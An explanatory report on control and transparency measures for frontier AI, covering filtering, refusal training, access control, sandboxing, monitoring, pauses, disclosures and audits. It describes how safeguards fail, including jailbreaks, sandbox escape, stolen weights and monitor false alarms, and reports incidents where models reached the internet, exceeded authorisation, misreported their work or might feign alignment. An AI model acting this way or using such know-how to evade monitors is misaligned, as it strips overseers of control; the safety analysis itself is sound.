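# Control and transparency as two categories of safety measures for frontier AI

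## What do "control" and "transparency" mean when applied to frontier AI safety?

Control and transparency are two broad categories of practices for managing catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at any given time. Control measures restrict or monitor what an AI system and its users do. Transparency measures give people outside the company that built the system information about its capabilities, the company's safeguards and what has gone wrong.

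General-purpose AI can do many different jobs, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and drafting letters, whereas a narrow system does one, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The model is the trained program at the core of general-purpose AI, and the system is the model together with the interface, content filters and other parts that turn it into a product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. The term is relative, so an unchanged model can stop being frontier AI as others overtake it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts models that anyone can download about 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues,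 2026) uses the term more loosely, for general-purpose systems as such. From here on, "frontier AI" means the most capable models of the day and the systems built on them.

In the safety literature, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance of very large harm, such as mass casualties, from misuse or loss of control. Misuse includes using a model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) describes possible early warnings of loss of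 control from controlled experiments and treats its likelihood as an open research question. AI can also cause harms such as fraud and job losses, but these are not catastrophic risks in this sense.

### The risk management cycle

People who work on AI safety have borrowed a repeating series of steps that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to manage danger. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divide it into four parts: identify the risks, analyse and evaluate them, reduce them, and govern the whole process. Ziosi and colleagues describe much the same process but stay closer to ISO 31000, the risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization. They add a planning stage at the start, separate analysis from evaluation, and note that reporting, monitoring and consultation run alongside every stage. One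 example of a risk to manage this way is that criminals will use a model that is good at finding software flaws to damage a power network.

The developer first has to identify that danger, which in this case appears on published lists of AI risks. For dangers that no list contains, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe the model without a fixed set of risks in mind. The developer then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the ability could lead to harm. For example, a gang could get access to the model, use it to find a flaw in software that the power company runs, break in, and cause a blackout.

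In the next step, analysis, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and compares the result with its risk tolerance, a level of risk that it has undertaken not to exceed. Campos and colleagues give the example of a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The US Federal Aviation Administration already applies a tolerance to aviation, accepting less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When Campos and colleagues wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind.

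Nobody can measure a yearly probability of harm directly from a model, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into two things that a developer can measure. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter stops. Suppose experts judge that a model with a certain hacking score and no safeguards would bring a 20% yearly chance of damage to infrastructure. If the tolerance is 10%, the safeguards have to cut that chance at least in half. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. A developer whose models keep getting better at hacking therefore has to keep improving its safeguards to hold the risk where it was. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against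 the gravest risks, so in practice a developer can mainly vary how capable it lets the model become.

To reduce the risk, the developer might block hacking requests, limit the strongest version of the model to customers whose identity it has checked, or hold back the release. ISO calls this stage "risk treatment", a wider term that also covers insuring against a risk or knowingly accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues use "mitigation" instead and leave out insurance and acceptance because neither reduces the harm itself.

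Governance determines who is responsible for these steps. Campos and colleagues want a named owner for each risk, a board that oversees senior managers' decisions about it, and an independent audit function that can challenge those decisions. In the example, these people could stop a manager who wanted to release the model on schedule and explain away its hacking score. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) also counts incident reporting, whistleblower protection and published documentation as governance. When an incident or a new model reveals a danger that nobody had listed, the developer repeats the process from the start.

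This cycle fits AI imperfectly. Standards bodies wrote most AI risk standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers' safety practices often do not match established risk management and may undermine it.

### Evaluations, safety frameworks and system cards

A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do. For catastrophic risk, the important evaluations test for dangerous skills, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results, but these have become harder to trust because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them than in ordinary use.

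A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risk. In it, the developer usually commits to putting stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

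A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. A model card is a similar document about the model alone. Adoption of both is uneven, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Working definitions

A measure, from here on, is any practice that someone adopts to manage risk, whichever category it belongs to.

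A control measure limits what an AI system or its users can do, or monitors for harmful activity so that someone can stop it. For example, a company that runs a chatbot might pass each answer through a classifier, a program that sorts text into safe and unsafe, before the user sees it. The company might also check who its customers are and close the accounts of criminals.

A transparency measure gives information about capabilities, safeguards or incidents to people outside the developer. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted without authorisation in a way that could have caused harm. Examples of transparency measures include publishing a system card and notifying a government agency that a model has broken into another company's computers. The information has to leave the company but does not have to reach the public, so a confidential filing with a regulator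 counts, but an internal memo about a model's hacking score does not.

Developers use control measures mainly at the risk-reduction stage of the cycle. Transparency measures belong mainly to governance and to the reporting that accompanies every stage. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, divides measures in nearly the same way, listing access controls and continuous monitoring under mitigation, and documentation, incident reporting and transparency reports under governance. Other writers group measures differently, and some measures fit both definitions.

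### Other meanings of "control"

The broadest definition of "control" comes from ISO. ERA's *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the 2018 edition of ISO 31000, which defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". The accompanying notes say that controls include, but are not limited to, "any process, policy, device, practice, or other conditions ..." with that effect, and warn that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". ISO kept the definition in its 2022 risk vocabulary but renamed the term "risk control", as shown in the identical Indian edition, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022).

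Disclosure can be a control under ISO's definition, which makes no exception for information. If a developer publishes a weakness in its safeguards and a competitor then repairs the same weakness in its own, publication has modified the risk. ISO has a separate term, "risk reporting", for communication that informs people inside or outside an organisation about the state of a risk, but one practice can meet both definitions. A risk manager trained on ISO 31000 could fairly object that transparency is a kind of control, not a separate category. That is true of ISO's term, so the working definition of a control measure is narrower and covers only limits and watching. ISO's warning that a control may not have its intended effect still applies, so a filter that fails to stop harmful requests is a control measure, though a poor one.

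Engineers use "control" more specifically to mean keeping a running system on course by measuring what it does and correcting it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, builds on this usage. It lists control as one of four areas of safety research, alongside risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems and societal resilience, and defines it as monitoring a system after it has been created and intervening where needed. This largely overlaps with the working definition, but a control measure can also be a limit that a developer sets before anyone runs the system, such as a restriction on which computers the model can reach.

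The term "access control" comes from computer security and refers to rules about who may use a model, its data or the machines it runs on. All such rules are control measures, but many control measures, such as filtering a model's answers, don't concern who has access.

Human control of AI is a condition rather than a safety measure, and people can lose it gradually. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) includes a passive form of this loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their own control erodes. Developers adopt some control measures to preserve human control, but others, such as filters against misuse, mainly protect people from other people.

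"AI control" is also the name of a research programme on keeping highly capable AI systems safe to use even if they might work against the people who oversee them.

### Other meanings of "transparency"

From here on, transparency means disclosure by an organisation. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, calls this "institutional transparency" and defines it as the degree to which organisations publicly disclose information, such as their training data, model design, safety measures or decision-making. The working definition of a transparency measure used here covers only disclosures about capabilities, safeguards and incidents, but it includes reports that are not made public and go only to a regulator or an external evaluator. An external evaluator is a person or body independent of the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims.

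Computer scientists often call a model transparent when people can understand its inner workings, including why it produced a particular output. A more exact term is interpretability. Some developers use interpretability techniques to supplement their evaluations and to monitor models in operation, although the Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) finds that it is still unclear how far the new techniques improve on simpler ones. Understanding a model's internals does not make the company that developed it more transparent unless the company discloses what it learns.

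Transparency can also mean that a model's reasoning is readable. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a program can inspect those steps for signs of harm, so readable reasoning mostly helps with monitoring, which in turn supports control. However, the written steps do not always reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

A company may also use labels, such as a notice telling customers that they are chatting with a machine, or a watermark that lets others recognise its model's pictures as artificial. These labels protect people from deception in a single conversation or image, but they do not show whether the model could help to make a weapon or whether anybody has tested it for that.

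## What do control measures do, and how does each reduce risk?

A control measure reduces risk by taking away something needed to cause harm. To cause a blackout, the gang in the power-network example needs a capable model, access to it, useful answers and enough time to act before anybody notices. The developer can try to deny the gang any of these. A model that acts without authorisation can likewise do damage only if it has the ability, a connection to the systems it would damage, and time before someone stops it.

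The most useful catalogue of these measures is a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers. It covers protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or carry out AI research on their own. The measures it includes are capability limits, behavioural training, access control, detection with intervention, and help for outside defenders. The last consists largely of sharing information, so it mostly belongs under transparency. The report leaves out the developer's own security, so protecting models against theft needs separate treatment. It mainly describes what the Forum's members do, and some of the methods are still experimental, so it is better evidence that these practices exist than that they work, although the Forum is frank about their weaknesses.

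### Limiting what a model can do

The simplest way to limit a model's abilities is data filtering, in which the developer removes material such as weapons instructions from the training data. Where filtering works, it protects people even if a criminal gets past every later safeguard or steals the model, because the model cannot pass on knowledge it does not have.

Filtering is difficult because dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. For example, the Frontier Model Forum notes that research on pathogens lets a model assist with vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Removing all such material would make the model much less useful for medicine and computer security. A model can also gain a dangerous ability by combining harmless information from different documents. And users can restore missing knowledge by including it in their requests or by fine-tuning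 the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

Researchers are also investigating unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge after training, and distillation, which uses a frontier model to train a narrower one. A distilled model might be good at medical diagnosis but lack the knowledge needed for biological weapons. The Forum considers both methods uncertain. Modest retraining may bring unlearned knowledge back, and distillation would require developers to build and maintain several specialised models. For now, developers rely more on safeguards applied after deployment.

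Testers could check whether a limit works by giving the same dangerous tasks to the limited model and to an otherwise identical model without the limit. They would then have to repeat the comparison after skilled people had tried to restore the ability, because a low score before then shows only that the model does not display the ability without such efforts.

### Training a model to behave well

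Developers also train models not to use the dangerous knowledge that remains. They show the model examples of good answers, including refusals, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that people rate highly or that other AI systems rate highly against written principles. The wider aim of making an AI system behave as its developers intend is called alignment.

Refusal training is a control measure that reduces misuse by blocking harmful answers to users, but it is fragile. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change a model's surface behaviour but leave its underlying abilities in place. A few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the training, and users can get round it with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to avoid refusal. If developers overcorrect, the model also refuses ordinary medical questions.

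Training a model to have good aims of its own is better seen as a complement to control than as a kind of control, and the Singapore Consensus also separates the two. If developers could be certain that a model would never want to do harm, they would have much less need to contain and monitor it. They can't be certain, because a model may learn a different goal from the intended one and still do well in training, or it may pretend to be aligned so that its developers leave it alone. The Forum says that the field lacks reliable ways to measure whether alignment methods work. OpenAI similarly said in a policy statement of 18 November 2026 that, at the present state of research, it could not rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covered the statement in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

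### Restricting who may use a model

Access control keeps a dangerous ability away from people likely to misuse it, while leaving it available to others. A developer might check customers' identities, sell only in certain countries, or offer a stronger version to approved users. The Frontier Model Forum describes a medical researcher who gets a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens because vaccine work requires such discussion. OpenAI runs two such programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI counts both among its protections against attackers.

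Developers can also widen access in stages. They might begin with a small group of partners under strict monitoring, then admit verified business customers and researchers, and finally open the model to the public. Limiting access at first gives developers a chance to find problems while few people can exploit them.

Access control depends on the developer knowing who its users are and what they intend. A criminal can use a false identity, open several accounts, or take over an approved researcher's account. Approved researchers can also misuse their own access. The Forum suggests stronger identity checks and security requirements for people with special access, but these reduce users' privacy and can shut out legitimate researchers. Access control also does little to prevent a model from acting without authorisation while working for an honest customer.

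A developer can test its access control by hiring people to apply under false pretences and counting how many get in. It can also check how often banned users return and how much of the misuse it discovers comes from accounts it had approved. It can't judge access control by the number of applicants it turns away, since it may be turning away the wrong people.

### Securing the model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, outside the developer's identity checks, filters and monitoring. A thief can also fine-tune the copy to remove its refusals. Weight security therefore blocks one way to bypass most of the other measures, and it matters more as the developer relies more on those measures.

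Developers usually protect a model's weights by limiting which employees and machines can reach the files and by watching for unusual copying. These precautions fail if an outsider breaks in or an employee with legitimate access takes a copy, and the developer cannot get a stolen copy back. Some developers choose to publish their weights, which gives up this protection and most forms of access control, so they have to rely more on limits they build into the model beforehand. Outsiders can also imitate a model without access to its weights by training another model on its answers. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI looks for users who attempt this.

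The absence of a known theft is weak evidence of security, because a skilled thief may leave no trace. Simulated break-ins by independent specialists would be better evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Global News, *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*). This self-reported figure suggests a serious effort, but it doesn't show how many issues remain or whether any of the fixed ones would have let someone reach the weights.

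### Containment

Containment restricts the computers, networks and data that a model can reach. It usually involves a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run programs without affecting anything outside. The developer might cut the sandbox off from the internet, limit which files the model can open, require a person's approval before it runs code, or cap how long it can work alone. These restrictions reduce risk by keeping harmful actions from affecting the outside world. They apply whether the model has bad aims, has made a mistake or is following a criminal's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum points out that they can limit the damage even after other safeguards have failed.

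The developer has to know every route out of the sandbox and keep each one closed. This gets harder as models become better at hacking, the same skill that makes containment necessary. OpenAI concluded from the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Containment also prevents a model from doing much of the work that customers and employees want, because it can't reach the internet or a company's code, so developers loosen containment as they put the model to use.

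The natural way to test a sandbox is to have someone try to escape it. OpenAI has teams of its own models try to escape from its sandboxes or reach the internet. If they fail, this shows that those models could not escape in the time they had. A stronger model might succeed, so the developer has to repeat the test with each new generation. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not claim its environments were impossible to breach.

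### Monitoring and intervention

Monitoring means inspecting a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions for signs of harm. It prevents harm only if a person or program acts on what it finds. The Frontier Model Forum lists responses that escalate with the seriousness of the problem: blocking or changing an answer, ending a session, sending the case to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting the police. A filter that acts immediately can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user. Reviewing old records is too late to stop that answer, but it can reveal a pattern across many sessions and stop the next attempt.

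A monitoring system works only if it covers the harmful activity, detects that it is harmful and triggers a response in time. To test this, a developer can measure what share of its computing activity the monitor covers, plant known harmful attempts and count how many the monitor detects, and time how long it takes to stop a harmful action. The developer also has to count false alarms, which become a serious problem when harm is rare.

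Suppose a monitor inspects a million sessions, 10 of which are harmful. It detects 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 10 harmful sessions, it flags 9.
- Of the 999,990 harmless sessions, it flags about 10,000.
- Reviewers therefore receive about 10,009 alerts, and fewer than one in a thousand is real.

If each alert took five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take more than 800 hours. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would catch only one more real case. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but for half of the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one in 111,000 harmless sessions. An advertised detection rate of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the false-alarm rate and roughly how common the harm is.

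A second check can make the workload manageable. If a slower, more careful program examined the 10,009 alerts with the same error rates as the first, it would pass on about 8 real cases and 100 false ones, which a small team could review in a day or so. The developer would then miss about 2 of the 10 harmful sessions instead of 1. This calculation assumes that the two programs make unrelated mistakes. People are often better than programs at judging ambiguous cases, but the Forum describes human review as slow and hard to scale. Human review also raises privacy concerns because strangers may read users' conversations.

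### Layered defence and common causes of failure

Since every measure can fail, developers combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. For example, if three layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts and fail independently, 0.1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

If a single cause defeats all three layers at once in 2% of cases, and the layers fail independently as before in the other 98%, the share of attempts that gets through is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. That is roughly 210 of 10,000 attempts, 21 times as many as when all failures are independent, and almost all of them come from the shared cause. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the total at about 2%, while adding one that missed 10% of attempts but did not share the weakness would cut it to about 0.2%.

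Stolen weights are one such common cause, because a thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids the developer's access checks, output filters and monitoring all at once. Another is an administrator's account that can switch off several safeguards. A developer should therefore check what its layers have in common before adding more. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it designed its network controls so that compromising a single task or supporting service would not be enough to give access to the internet.

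Testing safeguards one at a time cannot show how often they fail together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing individual components to find their weak points, and testing the whole system to find problems that appear only when components interact. A developer's own staff know the system well but may overlook the same problems as its designers. Outside specialists bring experience from other companies, and public rewards for finding flaws can attract people the developer would not have thought to hire. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they would expect an attacker to have, which makes the risk estimate more cautious.

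Some developers and researchers then try to estimate the risk that remains. They combine test results with experts' judgements about how many attackers there are, what resources they have and how long they would keep trying. The judgements are much less certain than the test results. A filter that stops 99% of attempts may be adequate against a few amateurs but not against a government agency that can try thousands of times.

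### OpenAI's safeguards in 2026

OpenAI has described its layers in unusual detail. In August 2026 it named three safeguards: monitoring, alignment, and security measures that limit what its systems can reach. The November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists four: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. It also divides a model's life into three stages. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, and the company relies on different safeguards in each, as 日本時事新聞 sets out:

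| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train, test and use it in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for ordinary work outside those environments | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, automated filters and investigation after the event |

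OpenAI emphasises containment during research, even though the public can't yet use the model. It gives three reasons: the model has not finished its safety training, researchers sometimes run it on a much larger scale than any customer would, and it takes huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. In one mathematics project, the company ran 10,000 agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring. Before allowing this use, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

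OpenAI has also published self-reported figures on how quickly it reacts and what monitoring costs. In August, it said that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the model's output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests to run a model, so the research halts rather than continuing unsupervised.

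The 35 seconds cover only the last part of a response. If the alert and the review each take their full 30 minutes, a job could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. An incident on 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, took longer. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a research model gained limited internet access, and the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. A person began to look into the alert within three minutes, but the training run didn't stop until about two and a half hours after the alert. A faster switch can shorten the shutdown but not the time staff take to decide on it.

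OpenAI estimates that monitoring at this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing power that a monitored model uses to produce its output, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. Before the summer, the company concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous. By November, it said that it monitored every internal use in which a model could operate tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

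OpenAI also says, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Raj reports that every research job in which agents run must now have an approved safety case. How much this protects against risk depends on how strict the approvers are.

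Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to its internal systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could work covertly against their developers and, if so, whether existing safeguards would detect this. The four organisations have not yet published their reports.

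### Withholding or delaying a model

A developer that doubts its other safeguards are strong enough can refuse to release a finished model, pause training, or postpone a particular use. Withholding a model from the public prevents almost all misuse by outsiders, as long as nobody steals the weights. It does less to reduce the risk of a model acting without authorisation inside the company, where only pausing training or internal use would help.

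Developers have long promised to pause development or deployment in some circumstances. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists readiness to do so among its suggested practices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these conditions. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

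OpenAI paused training or deployment of its models several times in 2026. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model reached the internet. It also paused internal deployment of a model designed for long tasks. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, and says that improving the model's results on those tests also made the model behave more safely in actual use. Such evidence makes a pause worthwhile, although here too it comes from the company.

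GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a withheld release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had become less prone to "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI gave up a product shortly before its developer conference, which makes the decision more convincing than a promise. Still, the company chose and ran the tests and set the standard itself. Outsiders can't tell from this decision how far short of that standard a model could fall and still be released.

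On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei said that the company wanted more time for safety and security work and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He stressed that no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Global News adds that Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

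At the same time, Anthropic adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is intended to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little or no human guidance. Amodei does not think models can do this alone yet, but he expects that they could in the near future. AI already appears to speed up AI development. According to Business Standard, METR found that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of AI assistance.

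Two weeks is short for this purpose, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If a developer finished a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would cover about an eighth of the time between models, while 60 to 90 days would cover half to three quarters. The rule also applies only to the newest model, so developers could still use older ones for research during the wait. Amodei has said Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

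A delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time to find and fix problems. Both companies acknowledge that delaying puts a developer at a disadvantage when rivals carry on. OpenAI has asked for common industry standards so that a company that takes longer over safety does not lose out to faster competitors. To judge whether a delay had worked, outsiders would need to know what the developer wanted to fix, what it tested afterwards and what result it required before going ahead. Business Standard notes that there is still no common method for deciding whether a model is safe to use in training its successor.

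## What do transparency measures disclose, to whom, and how can that reduce risk?

Transparency measures reduce risk indirectly. A filter can stop a harmful answer by itself, but publishing a report on the filter reduces risk only if someone outside the company acts on it, or if the developer finds and fixes a weakness while writing it. How much a disclosure helps therefore depends on what it contains, who receives it and whether it arrives in time.

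### What developers disclose

Outsiders use information about a model's capabilities to judge how much damage it could do. This information includes scores on hacking and biology tests, and estimates of how much the model speeds up the developer's own research. Outsiders also need information about safeguards, such as which of the model's actions a monitor inspects and how often testers got past the filters. A model that is good at hacking is less dangerous if only vetted customers can use it, but its hacking score doesn't reflect that restriction.

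Incident information shows how the safeguards performed in real use. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) recommends that developers also report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. It notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports at the time, covers only harms that happened and has little focus on catastrophic ones. Near misses matter most for catastrophic risk because developers and others can learn from them before a catastrophe happens.

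Developers can also disclose how they use a model and how they govern that use. Usage information covers the tasks a model does and how long it works without a person checking. Governance information covers who may use the model, what they may not do with it, and who decides when something goes wrong. The working definition of a transparency measure mentions neither, but outsiders often need both to judge a safeguard. For example, a rule that engineers must review code the model writes offers little protection if they skip most of it.

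### Who receives the information, and when

Each recipient can do something different with the same facts. A regulator may be able to order a change. An external evaluator has the skill to test a developer's claims but usually lacks the power to order one. Other developers can look for the same weakness in their own models, and a business customer such as a hospital can decide not to install the model or to limit what it does there. Publication reaches all of them, along with journalists and independent researchers, but it also reaches criminals.

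Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments receive details of training methods and upcoming training runs, while governments, other developers and independent experts all receive safety test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would have to contribute information to receive any, so that companies could not benefit from their rivals' disclosures without making their own. They admit that the two kinds of information overlap. A new alignment technique, for instance, is both a safeguard that others could copy and part of what makes the developer's product good.

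They also say that to make good use of such reports, a government body must be independent and technically competent, handle sensitive information securely, and have the resources and legal authority to respond. They think governments will need considerable time and talent to meet all these conditions.

The timing of a disclosure determines which decisions it can affect. If an evaluator receives a model before release, its findings can delay the launch. A document published with the model helps customers and researchers, but the developer has already decided to release it. Periodic reports can cover changes between releases, including in how the company uses AI internally. A fast report after an incident lets other companies check for the same problem, although the developer does not yet know the cause and may have to correct the report later.

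### The main instruments

Developers and their overseers use six main instruments, which differ in content, recipient and timing:

| Instrument | Main content | Usual recipients | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model's capabilities and safeguards | Public | At release |
| Safety framework | Capability thresholds and promised safeguards | Public | In advance, with later revisions |
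| Risk report | Risk from all of a developer's models, including internal ones | Public, with a fuller version for reviewers | Periodically |
| Incident report | What happened, why, and how the developer responded | Regulators, affected companies, sometimes the public | After an incident |
| Protected employee reporting | Problems that the company has hidden or overlooked | Regulators | When an employee notices a problem |
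| Audit or embedded evaluation | The evidence behind the developer's claims | Evaluators, then the public | Before release, periodically or continuously |

System cards often give results without enough detail for anyone to check them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer reporting that outside testers found its model gave no meaningful help with weapons. To assess that claim, a reader would need to know how the testers worked, what level of help would have counted as meaningful, and why. Developers almost never publish those details. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce.

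A safety framework gives outsiders a standard to hold the developer to. If a system card shows that a model has reached one of the framework's thresholds, anyone can ask where the promised safeguards are. This works only if the threshold is clear enough for outsiders to tell when a model has reached it. The developer can also rewrite the framework, so outsiders have to compare versions.

Risk reports cover a developer's models together at a given date. Anthropic publishes such reports and gives outside reviewers a more detailed private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the part of the August 2026 report about AI that speeds up AI research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's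 early warning threshold.

A useful incident report explains what the model did, how long it took anyone to notice, which safeguards failed and what the developer has changed. Some laws now require such reports, and OpenAI has an incident disclosure framework. Developers still have considerable influence over how outsiders understand an incident, because they hold the records of what the model did.

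Employees can correct a company's misleading account, since they may know about problems it omits. A company hotline is part of internal governance and becomes a transparency measure only if employees may also report their concerns outside the company. They need legal protection to do so because they could lose their jobs. Employee reporting is the only instrument in the table that can work against the company's wishes, which makes it a valuable check on all the others. However, one employee sees only part of a large company and may misjudge it, so whoever receives the report has to investigate.

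### Audits and embedded evaluators

In an audit, an outsider checks a developer's claims against evidence or a stated standard. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to its staff and systems. Embedded evaluation is recent, and companies and evaluators are still negotiating the terms.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early step towards it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR found it plausible that agents could start small rogue deployments, but not that they could make them hard to shut down.

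METR acknowledged that this exercise had limits. A company could withdraw at any point before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not have told the public. Companies could also remove private details, and METR disclosed a removal only where it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Readers could trust that the report gave METR's honest view, but it was not a complete record of what METR saw.

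In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out the terms. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public but may not reveal what they hide. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

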